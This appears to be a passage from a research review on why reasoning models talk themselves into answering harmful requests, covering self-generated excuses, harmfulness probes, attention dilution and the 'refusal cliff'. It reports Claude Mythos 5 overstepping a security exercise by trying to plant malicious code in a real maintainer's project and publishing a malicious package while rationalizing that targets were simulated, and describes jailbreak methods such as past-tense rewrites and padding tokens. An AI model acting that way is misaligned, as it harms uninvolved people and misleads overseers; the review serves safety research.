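The model might be losing its recognition of harm as it writes, revising a correct judgment, or justifying a decision it has already made. All three processes can produce the same trace, but each would lead to different results if researchers intervened at the point where the excuse appears.

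| Explanation | Harmfulness signal if a neutral sentence replaces the excuse | Final answer if a neutral sentence replaces the excuse | Verdict if asked just after the excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost recognition | Falls anyway | Usually still complies | Often "safe" |
| Revised judgment | Holds up | More often refuses | Often "safe" |
| Justification of an earlier decision | Holds up | Usually still complies | "Unsafe" |

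Perceived harmfulness barely changed when the regenerated sentences were something other than an excuse, so the drop depends on what the model writes rather than how much it writes. This is evidence against the model losing sight of harm simply because its reasoning gets longer, at least over short traces. The traces had at most 500 tokens, so a slow decline could easily have gone undetected.

Checking whether the final answer changes when the excuse is replaced would show whether the excuse is a revised judgment or a justification. Yong and Bach report how the replacement changed the scores, but not what the model then answered. Ri and colleagues tested other reasoning models and found that most changes of stance had no significant effect on the final answer. That result favors the view that the excuse is a justification, as does the fact that the outcome can be predicted early. But many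 changes of stance are not excuses, and those that did have an effect nearly always moved the answers in the direction their wording implied.

Excuses can affect a model's behavior when it hasn't yet decided whether to comply. Yong and Bach took excuses from s1.1-7B's reasoning traces, appended them to StrongREJECT prompts, and gave the prompts to five chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. These models refuse nearly all the original prompts, but they complied more often with the excuses added. The excuses can therefore persuade other models. However, the chat models took the innocent purpose in the excuses as information from the user, so the experiment doesn't measure how much excuses persuade the model that writes them.

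Yong and Bach's hypothesis combines revision and justification. They propose that reasoning training makes the model more inclined to comply, and that the model then plays down the harm so that it can comply. In support, s1.1-7B's compliance score was already much higher than the chat model's at the last token of the prompt, before it had written any excuse. The inclination could produce the excuse, which could then lower perceived harmfulness enough to tip a borderline case toward compliance. On this account, an action failure is developing at the start of the trace, and there may also be a recognition failure by the end.

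Asking the model for a verdict right after the excuse would help to test this, especially alongside a probe trained on harmful and harmless requests. Yong and Bach asked for verdicts only on the prompts themselves. An "unsafe" verdict on a prompt is compatible with all three explanations, because the model hadn't yet written anything that could change its verdict.

### Refusing despite the excuse

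Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safety reasoning from STAR-1 to the original training data for s1.1-7B and retrained it from the same chat model. This changed the model's answers more than the excuses in its reasoning. Harmful compliance fell sharply, with no loss of accuracy in mathematics or science. In a Llama model trained the same way, it fell from 81.7 to 8.1 percent on StrongREJECT.

The repair worked less well against jailbreaks. On StrongREJECT prompts rewritten in the past tense, harmful compliance fell from 88.6 to 16.8 percent, and on WildJailbreak it fell from 90.7 to 19.7 percent. For the Llama model, using all 1,000 STAR-1 examples instead of 50 made little difference on WildJailbreak. Yong and Bach suggest that the training data would need to include adversarial prompts, since STAR-1's harmful requests are plain ones.

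More than a third of the retrained model's safe outputs still had excuses in their traces, so an excuse is not enough to make a model comply. The model's compliance score had fallen, which fits the idea that excuses lead to compliance only in a model that is already inclined to help.

The share of traces with excuses is hard to interpret, because a model can mention an excuse in order to reject it. In the paper's example, a user asks how to write a computer virus. The model considers explaining viruses in a historical context, notes that even curiosity or an educational setting wouldn't justify giving instructions, and refuses, as a careful person might. It would help to know whether perceived harmfulness still fell at the sentences that mention excuses. If it did, the retrained model was refusing despite a lower estimate of harm. Otherwise, training had stopped the excuses from lowering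 that estimate.

Yong and Bach did not report over-refusal. Ri and colleagues found that training Qwen3-8B on the full STAR-1 set raised it sharply, so a general shift towards refusal could explain part of the repair. Fifty examples mixed into other training may have a smaller effect.

### What the wording reveals

Some excuses concede that a request is harmful and others deny it, so their wording might help to separate an action failure from a revised judgment. Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarmThoughts*, label every sentence in 1,018 traces from four open-weight reasoning models, all from cases where the trace was at least partly harmful. Their 16 labels describe what a sentence does in the reasoning. Four of them concern how a model gets past its own objections:

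| Label | What the sentence does | Number of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | Accepts that the model should refuse, then overrides this | 296 |
| Performative safety | Adds a warning after the model has decided to help | 678 |
| Constraint reframing | Presents the task as acceptable, for example as theory or fiction | 660 |
| Intent rationalization | Gives the user a benign motive that justifies helping | 780 |

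In sentences with the first two labels, the model does not deny the harm, so these sentences read like action failures. In sentences with the other two, it does deny the harm, and these make up about 60 percent of the total for the four labels. If the sentences could be taken at face value, revised judgments would be somewhat more common than knowing compliance in these traces.

Intent rationalization is defined as starting from the conclusion that the model will comply and working backwards to a reason. Annotators see only the sentence and its context, and can't distinguish this from a sincere change of mind, so when they apply the label they are partly assuming the model's motive. The taxonomy has a separate label, intent assessment, for sentences in which the model considers the user's purpose without settling on one. Intent assessment is ten times as common, with 7,849 sentences, so merely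 raising the possibility of an innocent motive is a poor sign that a model is about to rationalize complying.

Kakkar and colleagues looked at the five sentences before the first one that plans or supplies harmful content. In 70 percent of the traces that reached this point, none of the five expressed caution or prepared the way for compliance. Some of these traces may still contain an excuse further back, which this measure would miss. The result fits Yong and Bach's finding that self-jailbreaking explains only part of the failures.

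The labels are uncertain. Human annotators agreed well on 691 sentences, with kappa values of 0.74 and 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full set of 56,931 sentences. Kakkar and colleagues validated its labels by showing that each was about as common as in the human sample, which doesn't establish that individual sentences are labelled correctly.

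Linear probes on the hidden states separated harmful from safe sentences with an F1 score above 0.85, but the average over all 16 labels fell to between 0.46 and 0.50. In all four models, the direction for refusal suppression was nearly perpendicular to the one for risk acknowledgment, the label for sentences that simply note that something is dangerous. So the hidden states differ between noting a risk and overriding it. But each measurement averages over the words of a sentence, so the difference could come from the wording as much as from a decision.

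### Claude Mythos 5 and the simulated target

Most of the available evidence on the strongest models comes from text. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise that required it to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, the model tried to get malicious code into a software project maintained by a real person with no connection to the exercise. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026).

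Unlike in self-jailbreaking, the task itself was legitimate, but the model chose a harmful way to complete it. It excused this by writing that its target, the maintainer, was a simulated character and therefore part of the exercise.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools. Separately, they asked it whether attacking would harm a real person.

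After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still went on attacking or preparing to attack in every run. Only an added section telling it not to attack made a large difference, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

If the model had attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated, weakening that belief should have made attacks rarer, but it did not. The result therefore fits better with the model using the belief to justify the attack than with the belief changing its judgment of harm. In s1.1-7B, by contrast, steering the model to perceive more harm did restore refusals, although steering alters hidden states directly, while a clarification only adds text that the model can discount.

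The gap between what models say and what they do also depends on the question they are asked. Six of seven models showed a clear gap when Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the attack would harm a real person, but only three, including Mythos 5, did when the question was just whether the maintainer was real. A model's answer to a direct question may also differ from what it represents while it works on the task, as the computer-use agents in *SEAM* suggest.

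The traces seldom show a model squarely weighing the harm. Among runs in which a model continued the attack, between 11 and 57 percent contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, depending on the model. Often the model also wrote in the same trace that the target or the environment was simulated. In the remaining runs, the models may have failed to recognize the harm, or they may have recognized it without writing about it.

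Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It cited a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers have one. It also argued circularly that the exercise must have a solution and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 invalid justifications, mostly from answers to direct questions, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honest mistakes would presumably sometimes support the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also gave invalid justifications more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely cause.

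Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, though the evidence didn't support this. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. They say their evidence for this cause is indirect because they had little information about the training. They add that they had no independent way to verify the traces and answers, which both come from the model under investigation.

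Hidden states provide a little evidence about a different incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first concluded that the model had believed this, but withdrew that conclusion in September 2026, writing that it should not have made such strong claims from the model's statements alone. Other instances of Mythos 5, shown the same tool outputs one at a time without the preceding context, were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Anthropic's analysis of the model's activations weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. If that holds up, a reasoning trace can look like a failure to recognize harm even when the model's hidden states still represent the warning signs.

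## Whether length alone weakens the signal

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, far more than the traces Yong and Bach studied contain. The harmfulness signal could fade over a trace that long, regardless of its content. The proposed cause is that the model attends less to the request as the trace grows.

The effect of length alone is hard to test because longer text usually differs in content too. Longer inputs, longer reasoning and changes in what the reasoning contains may each affect the signal differently. Most of the evidence comes from long inputs.

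### How attention gets diluted

An attention head gives each token it can read a score s, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, using a function called softmax:

share of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Attention weights sum to 1, so each added token reduces the share left for the others. Suppose the 20 tokens of a harmful request each score 2, and 500 other tokens score 0. A token's weight is proportional to exp(score), which is about 7.39 for a score of 2 and 1 for a score of 0. The request therefore gets 148/648 of the attention, or 23 percent. With 5,000 other tokens, its share falls to 148/5,148, or 3 percent.

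The request's score can also rise. An increase of ln 10, from 2 to about 4.3, multiplies its parts by ten, giving it 1,478 out of 6,478, or 23 percent again. For a relevant token to keep its share, the gap between its score and the rest must grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) shows. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if a head's scores have fixed upper and lower limits, every token's share must eventually shrink towards zero, though not necessarily within a few thousand tokens. Some designs correct for length, and *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) tests one that multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input's size.

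Content can matter more than length. Adding 100 tokens with a score of 3 to the original 500 reduces the request's share from 23 to 6 percent. The same drop would take about 2,000 tokens with a score of 0.

Less attention to the request also needn't weaken the harmfulness signal. Attention heads can read from the trace as well, and the trace may repeat the request or contain a statement that it is harmful, so later tokens could get the signal from there.

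### Safety classifiers reading long texts

The clearest evidence of dilution comes from safety classifiers, models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short safe or unsafe passages inside neutral Wikipedia text, making inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. As the text grew, detection of unsafe passages fell from 73 to 23 percent, averaged over 15 classifier configurations, while recognition of safe passages fell by only about 1 percentage point.

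Chen and colleagues measured attention in six of the classifiers, at the token where the model outputs its verdict. Attention to the unsafe passage was 3.0 to 5.1 times lower in the longest texts than in the shortest. The longest texts were 128 times as long, so the classifiers seem to have offset much of the dilution from the added text.

As a control, Chen and colleagues filled the whole text with copies of the unsafe passage. Attention to unsafe text no longer fell, but detection still dropped from 85 to 68 percent. Dilution therefore seems to explain most, but not all, of the loss with neutral text. Some of the remaining drop may come from how odd the repeated text is.

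In the same study, hiding everything except the unsafe passage raised detection from 48 to 70 percent, while keeping the same amount of random filler visible instead lowered it to 24 percent. Amplifying attention to the passage in the heads that usually locate it raised detection by up to 6.4 points, but doing the same in random heads didn't help. The smaller gain suggests that these heads account for only part of the problem.

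A practical version of this repair works without locating the unsafe passage. It divides all of a head's scores by a number below 1, which widens the gaps between them. Dividing by 0.5 in the example above doubles the request's score to 4 and leaves the other scores at 0, so the request's share among 5,000 other tokens rises from 3 to 18 percent. On Chen and colleagues' main benchmark, this method raised the classifiers' average F1 score from 65 to 76. Splitting the text into short pieces and checking each one raised it to 82.

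These classifiers processed long inputs rather than their own reasoning. Their developers trained them mostly on short texts. The filler was neutral Wikipedia text that didn't discuss the unsafe passage, though Chen and colleagues chose some of it for its similarity to the passage. A reasoning trace is mostly about the request, so attention could drop much less there.

### Neutral text and competing text

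Neutral filler barely reduced accuracy in another kind of task. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, asked five small models to retrieve a number from a text. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed at 96 percent or higher with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. When Liu filled the same space with similar statements, some of which gave a different number for the same item, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent.

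Over 126,473 trials, the share of attention left on the correct statement explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how much performance dropped, depending on the model. The logarithm of the text's length explained 2 to 8 percent. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, performance hardly dropped until the share of attention on the correct statement fell to about 0.35, and then performance dropped steeply. These are correlations, since Liu didn't alter attention directly.

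The result may differ from *LongGuard*'s because the tasks differ. Liu's question repeats the words the model has to look for, whereas a classifier has to find unsafe passages without being given their wording. A reasoning model probably has an easier search than the classifier because its trace keeps returning to the request.

If the harmfulness signal works like Liu's retrieval task, thousands of tokens of neutral reasoning would weaken it little, while one excuse could weaken it a lot. An excuse such as "The user is writing a story" competes with the request as an account of what the user wants. This fits Yong and Bach's results for excuses and Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiment, in which nearly identical openings led to opposite outcomes.

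However, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that length hurts performance even when the added tokens can't take any attention. Its experiment hid those tokens from the attention heads but kept the gap they created between the evidence and the question. With 30,000 hidden tokens, the performance of both models tested fell by at least 7.9 percent. When Liu hid 32,000 tokens of filler the same way in the retrieval task, accuracy fell by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Liu attributes the loss to the gap, which is unlike anything in the models' training. Even so, about 4,000 tokens of visible blank space lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 59 to 36 percent.

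Unfamiliar input can affect refusal too. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) added up to 128 meaningless tokens to the input of ten chat models. In most of the models, harmful and harmless requests stayed almost as well separated in the hidden states as before. But Llama-3.1-8B, which had refused most harmful requests, complied with 77.5 percent of them with 128 extra tokens in the input. Dilution is an unlikely cause, because in the worked example 128 more tokens would lower the request's share of attention only from 23 to 19 percent.

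### Harmful aims that the model has to infer

Long inputs do little to make models comply with explicit harmful requests. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful aims, surrounded by up to 64,000 tokens of text from books. In one condition, the text stated the request outright. In three others, the model had to infer the aim by combining information from different places. Fu and colleagues counted an answer as safe unless a judge model decided it completely fulfilled the harmful aim.

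When the request was stated outright, models answered safely 100 percent of the time with no added text and 95 percent of the time at 64,000 tokens. When they had to infer the aim, those figures were 55 and 42 percent. Having to infer the aim therefore reduced safe answers much more than length did, and nearly all the effect of length had appeared by 16,000 tokens.

The small average drop in safe answers to explicit requests is evidence against severe dilution, but doesn't show that the harmfulness signal stayed constant. The requests were blunt, so the signal could have weakened considerably and still led to refusal. The averages also hide large differences between models. For inferred aims, safe answers fell from 91 to 40 percent in GPT-OSS-120B but rose from 44 to 60 percent in Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking. For explicit requests, safe answers fell to 55 percent in Gemini 3 Flash.

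Agents show similar differences. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded the input of tool-using models with up to 200,000 tokens. With the padding, refusals of harmful tasks rose from about 5 to 40 percent in GPT-4.1-nano and fell sharply in Grok 4 Fast. Both models also became much worse at harmless tasks, so these changes may be weak evidence of whether they recognized harm.

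The cases in which Fu and colleagues left models to infer a harmful aim are the best candidate so far for a true recognition failure, but only if the models had enough information to recognize the harm and didn't. The evidence that they inferred the aim is indirect. Three of the models worked out harmless aims presented in the same way in 95 to 100 percent of cases, though Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish how the models processed the harmful ones. The unsafe answers provide some further evidence, because each fulfilled the original aim, so the model must have combined most of the relevant information. But it could have assembled a procedure without representing what the procedure was for.

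The reasoning traces suggest that this often happened. Fu and colleagues classified GPT-OSS-20B's answers to inferred aims at 16,000 tokens, with the model set to three levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Average trace length | Safe | Unsafe, trace does not recognize harm | Unsafe, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
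| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low effort, 78 percent of the unsafe answers came from traces that didn't recognize the harm. But a 311-character trace is only about 50 words, which leaves little room to mention harm even if the hidden states marked it. In 54 percent of the cases Fu and colleagues constructed, at least one piece of information by itself gave the model a hint of harm.

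Probing the hidden states would help to settle the matter, but Fu and colleagues did not do this. A harmfulness probe at the end of the request could show whether the model represents an inferred aim as harmful before it starts to reason, and probes in the trace could show whether it does so later. But a low reading would be ambiguous, because a probe trained on explicit requests might fail to detect harm that the model has inferred. Fu and colleagues' explicit requests, placed in the same long texts, would be a useful comparison, but the probe would also need testing on inferred aims that the model calls harmful in its trace.

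The models answered more safely when they reasoned more, the opposite of what dilution predicts. When GPT-OSS-120B had to infer the aim, its share of safe answers at 64,000 tokens rose from 12 percent at low reasoning effort to 63 percent at high effort. The extra reasoning may give the model time to work out what the information means as a whole. But the effort setting changes the model's instructions as well as the length of its trace, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

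### Making the reasoning longer

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that refusal-related activity and relative attention to the harmful words both fell in one model as unrelated reasoning grew longer.

By contrast, Ri and colleagues found that forcing their models to reason longer barely changed compliance. They blocked the marker that ends the trace and let the models write whatever came next, so the content could vary along with the length. They also measured only behavior, so they could have missed a weaker harmfulness signal if whether the model would comply was already settled.

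Research on whether models follow instructions gives dilution mixed support. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) describes an experiment that prolonged the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by adding "Wait" each time it was about to stop. The longer it reasoned, the fewer of the user's constraints its answers satisfied. Repeating the constraints at the end of the trace raised the share of answers that satisfied all of them from 17 to 22 percent in this model and from 44 to 59 percent in Qwen3-32B, but both models then solved fewer math problems. The improvement is consistent with dilution, but a reminder could also help a model that had attended to the constraints but given them too little weight.

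*When Thinking Fails* (2025) also found that reasoning usually reduced attention to the constraints, and that the average reduction was larger when reasoning made the model break them. But reasoning length had no meaningful correlation with how well models followed instructions. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found that in models that reason about images, longer reasoning reduced attention to the image but increased attention to the user's instruction. A longer trace therefore doesn't necessarily reduce attention to every earlier token, and may even increase attention to the request.

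In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), predictions of harmfulness from hidden states stopped improving after about 1,000 reasoning tokens. This is only a hint about long traces, because each prediction drew on the whole trace so far and so doesn't show whether the signal persisted in later tokens.

None of these studies measures the harmfulness signal while varying the length of a reasoning trace and holding its content fixed. Researchers could adapt the design of *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), which examines how reasoning changes a model's interpretation of "some" and "or". The paper varies the number of reasoning tokens without changing the model's weights or template. Separately, it inserts a sentence into the trace and compares its effect with that of neutral sentences of the same token length.

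A safety version of this experiment could insert neutral passages of different lengths into some reasoning traces about harmful requests, insert excuses of the same lengths into others, and apply the same frozen harmfulness probe just after each insertion. If length alone weakens the signal, the probe's reading should fall as the neutral passages get longer. If competing content weakens it, a short excuse should lower the reading more than a long neutral passage does. The experiment would also need harmless requests with the same insertions, because a long passage could shift the probe's readings for both kinds of request.

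## The drop in refusal at the end of reasoning

A reasoning trace always ends with a closing marker surrounded by line breaks, and the final answer starts right after it. Yin and colleagues found that in some models that often help with harmful requests, a refusal probe gives high readings through most of the trace, then very low ones at these closing tokens. They call this drop the refusal cliff. A lengthening trace should dilute a signal gradually, so dilution can't easily explain a drop within a few tokens.

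### The probe and its curve

Yin and colleagues trained their probe on complete sequences, each with a prompt, a reasoning trace and the closing tokens. In half of the sequences, the model refused a harmful request from AdvBench, a standard set of such requests. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" appeared in its first 32 tokens. The other half came from UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations, and paired harmless prompts with helpful answers.

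The probe's input is one hidden state from each sequence, taken from the last layer at the last closing token. Its output is the refusal score. Although it was trained on only 256 examples, the probe was accurate on held-out cases and also worked well on JailbreakBench, which was not in its training data.

Yin and colleagues then applied the probe to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace, and rescaled positions to a 0–100 range so they could compare traces of different lengths. In poorly aligned models, including R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B, the score rises gradually, levels off and then falls steeply at the last few tokens. The plateau is about as high as in well-aligned models from the same family. The fall is larger in deeper layers.

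Some of the ten reasoning models in the study do not show this sharp drop. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which are better aligned, show little or no drop, and their refusal scores may even rise as they finish reasoning.

The location of the fall matters because Mao and colleagues place the failure earlier, at the reasoning steps where the model overrides its own judgment. If the refusal score dropped permanently at such a step, this would happen at a different point in each trace, and the average over many traces would slope gently downwards. A plateau suggests that such lasting drops are uncommon in the models with a cliff, but it doesn't rule out temporary drops, which averaging would hide.

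### The search for the responsible heads

The closing tokens are nearly identical in every trace, so earlier tokens must make the model refuse after some traces and comply after others. Yin and colleagues therefore looked for the cause in the attention heads.

They tested the heads one at a time. For each head, they took its output at the closing tokens, set the outputs of the other heads in its layer to zero, and calculated the vector Δ that this head alone would add to the residual stream. They then gave this vector to the probe, leaving out the sigmoid:

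s = w·Δ + b

Suppose the refusal probe has the weights used in the first section, w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1. A head that adds (0.4, −0.2) gets 0.6 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.3, and one that adds (−0.6, 0.4) gets −0.9 − 0.2 − 1 = −2.1. Since b is the same for every head, it doesn't affect their ranking. Without b, the first head contributes +0.7, which pushes towards refusal, and the second contributes −1.1, which pushes away from it. If the complete hidden state is (1, 1), the refusal score is 0.5. Without the second head's contribution, the state would be (1.6, 0.6) and the score would be 0.75.

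Most heads had little effect on refusal, but a small number, scattered through the deeper layers, strongly reduced it. Yin and colleagues named these refusal suppression heads.

This ranking counts only what a head adds directly, but a head can also affect the output by changing what later layers compute. Yin and colleagues therefore tested the heads by ablation, scaling each chosen head's output to zero. They also rescaled the result to keep its overall size stable, which helps keep the text coherent.

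Ablating 3 percent of the heads, or about 31 of the 1,024 in R1-Llama-8B, brought harmful compliance below 10 percent. Before the ablation, R1-Llama-8B complied with 32 percent of harmful requests on JailbreakBench and 19 percent on WildJailbreak, while R1-Qwen-7B complied with 31 and 38 percent, respectively. Ablating 10 percent of the heads more than doubled the refusal score, but Yin and colleagues did not generate answers at that level because removing so many heads can make a model's output collapse.

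Ablating the heads was almost certain to raise the refusal score, since Yin and colleagues chose them for lowering it. The fall in harmful compliance is better evidence, and it shows that these heads help the model comply. It is less certain that their function is to suppress refusal. The probe contrasts refusals with ordinary answers, so a head that only helps the model start an ordinary answer would also lower the refusal score. The paper doesn't report ablating random heads, which would have provided a baseline, or testing the ablated models on harmless prompts, which would have shown whether they could still answer normally.

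*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) describes a case where committing to an answer seems to compete with refusal. It tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on open-ended and multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Refusal built up gradually through the layers when the question was open-ended, but the models settled on a letter in the middle layers when it was multiple-choice. The contrast appeared for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, even though the models refused open-ended questions on these subjects at very different rates, so it seems to depend on the format. Some of the refusal suppression heads could be committing the model to an answer in a similar way.

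Yin and colleagues give three reasons for caution about ablation. Removing a head may damage unrelated abilities, because a single activation can combine features that serve several purposes. Other components can also compensate for a missing one, which limits what ablation can achieve. Finally, ordinary software for running models does not support this kind of intervention.

They also left the MLPs largely unexamined, though MLPs can transform the information that attention heads retrieve. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that a fairly small subset of heads carried most of the refusal signal in three fine-tuned models, and that late-layer MLPs also contributed. The MLPs' contribution was clearest in refusals based on a lack of knowledge, so they may matter less in refusals of harmful requests.

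### Cutting the reasoning short

Yin and colleagues also cut the models' reasoning off at different points, inserted the marker that ends reasoning, and made the models answer immediately. With less reasoning, the drop at the end was smaller and the models refused more often.

One explanation is that a shorter trace gives the attention heads at the closing tokens less text that favors helping. Another is that the model hasn't yet worked out how to carry out the request, which would make a refusal easier to write than an answer. Researchers could test the two explanations by cutting some traces after the plan but before the excuse, and others after the excuse but before the plan.

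A trace can also make a refusal harder to reverse. When Yang and colleagues steered R1-Llama-8B away from refusal in *Beyond a Single Direction*, they reversed 39 percent of refusals with the original trace and 70 percent with the trace removed. This is compatible with Yin and colleagues' result if a trace reinforces whichever outcome it is leading to. Yang and colleagues started from refused requests, so their traces mostly supported refusal, while many of the traces that Yin and colleagues cut short would have ended in compliance.

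Switching reasoning off gives mixed results. Ri and colleagues found that it tended to make three of their models less compliant and GPT-OSS-20B more compliant. Results differ even within the Qwen3 family. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests. With reasoning off, 7 to 15 percent of answers were harmful, compared with 14 to 23 percent with it on. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that reasoning made the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion) less safe, but made mid-sized ones safer.

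The kind of reasoning matters as well as the amount. Yan and colleagues started the models' reasoning with a statement, such as one that the model would look for simple confirmation without reconsidering. Statements like this raised the rate of harmful answers by about 10 percentage points on average across eight models, compared with statements encouraging careful thought.

They also fine-tuned the same eight models on two versions of a set of worked math solutions of similar length. One version took shortcuts, such as relying on assumptions, and the other had those shortcuts edited out. Harmful answers became more common in all eight models after training on the version with shortcuts, but less common in five after training on the edited version. In Qwen3-4B, the rate rose by 22 points with the shortcuts and fell by 6 without them. Part of the benefit of cutting a trace short may therefore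 come from removing careless reasoning rather than from the shorter length.

### Choosing training examples by the size of the drop

Because ablation is impractical for most users, Yin and colleagues used the cliff to choose examples for safety training instead. They gave each example a misalignment score:

misalignment score = plateau refusal score − final refusal score

If the plateau is at 0.8 and the final score is 0.2, the misalignment score is 0.6. If the refusal score stays at 0.2 throughout, the misalignment score is 0, even if the model helps with the request. The method therefore favors requests where the refusal score was high before the model complied over those where it was low from the start. If the plateau represents recognized harm, the method selects action failures and misses recognition failures.

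The paper defines the plateau as the mean score in its introduction but as the maximum in its description of the method. For example, if the plateau averages 0.8 but reaches 0.99 at one token, a final score of 0.2 gives a misalignment score of 0.6 by the first definition and 0.79 by the second. Extreme readings are more likely in a long trace, so using the maximum could favor long traces. Such readings may be common, because in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, single-token readings of a harmfulness probe changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next.

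Yin and colleagues ranked about 40,000 training examples from WildJailbreak and fine-tuned R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B on the 700 with the highest scores. For comparison, they trained on the full set, on examples chosen by keyword rules, and on examples chosen by the safety classifier LlamaGuard. The table gives harmful compliance rates in percent.

| Training examples | Number | R1-Llama-8B, JailbreakBench | R1-Qwen-7B, JailbreakBench | R1-Llama-8B, WildJailbreak | R1-Qwen-7B, WildJailbreak |
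|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| Full set | about 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Chosen by keyword rules | 21,566 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Chosen by LlamaGuard | 5,616 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Highest misalignment scores | 700 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The 700 examples produced most of the improvement with less than 2 percent of the data, though the full set gave lower rates in every column. The smaller set also did slightly less damage to other abilities. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, R1-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 42.7 to 41.7 percent with 700 examples and to 40.7 percent with the full set. R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy fell from 45.4 to 44.7 percent with 700 examples and to 42.9 percent with the full set.

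The experiment did not include a group trained on 700 randomly chosen examples. Yong and Bach repaired s1.1-7B with only 50 examples of safety reasoning, not selected by any such score, so a few hundred might work well however they are chosen. Yin and colleagues also did not measure over-refusal, so a general shift towards refusing could explain part of the improvement.

### What the plateau measures

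Yin and colleagues interpret the plateau as an intention to refuse, which the suppression heads then override. The probe's training data allow another interpretation, because all the refusals were responses to harmful requests and all the ordinary answers were responses to harmless ones. A probe could accurately separate the two groups by whether the model refuses, whether the request is harmful, or what the request is about.

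Suppose the probe relies equally on a harmfulness signal and a refusal signal:

refusal score = sigmoid(4 × harmfulness + 4 × refusal − 4)

If both signals are 1 for a refused harmful request and 0 for an ordinary conversation, the probe's scores are 0.98 and 0.02, which separate the training examples almost perfectly. A harmful request that the model is never inclined to refuse would have a refusal signal of 0 throughout. If its harmfulness signal is 1.5 during the trace and 0.5 at the closing tokens, the score falls from 0.88 to 0.12, giving the curve a plateau and a cliff even though the model never intended to refuse.

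Well-aligned models show a similar plateau, but they presumably both recognize harm and intend to refuse, so the plateau could represent either. A comparison within one model would be more useful. If the plateau represents an intention to refuse, it should be higher for harmful requests that the model eventually refuses than for equally harmful ones that it helps with.

The probe is also better suited to the end of the curve than to earlier points, because Yin and colleagues trained it only on the last closing token. Everywhere else in the trace, they applied it to tokens unlike its training examples. Probes can fail when moved to new conditions. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which studies harmful requests written in code, tried to use a transferred probe to tell whether a model had failed to represent harm or failed to act on it, but withdrew the attempt.

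A probe's reading could also change at the closing tokens for reasons unrelated to refusal, because those tokens are formatting and the rest of the trace is mostly ordinary prose. Similarly, format largely accounts for the opening "Okay" that Yang and colleagues studied in *First Token Matters*.

Yin and colleagues answer that the same closing tokens follow harmless prompts, where no cliff appears. This is weak evidence if harmless prompts already have low refusal scores, since a score near zero has little room to fall. The probe's accuracy is better evidence. At the last closing token, the probe correctly classified nearly all held-out refusals, so the score there must stay high when the model is about to refuse. In Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, the score also reaches the end of the trace without a large fall. A low final score therefore probably does indicate that the model is about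 to help. J(t), Ri and colleagues' measure of the separation between refusals and compliances, also rises at the end of the trace.

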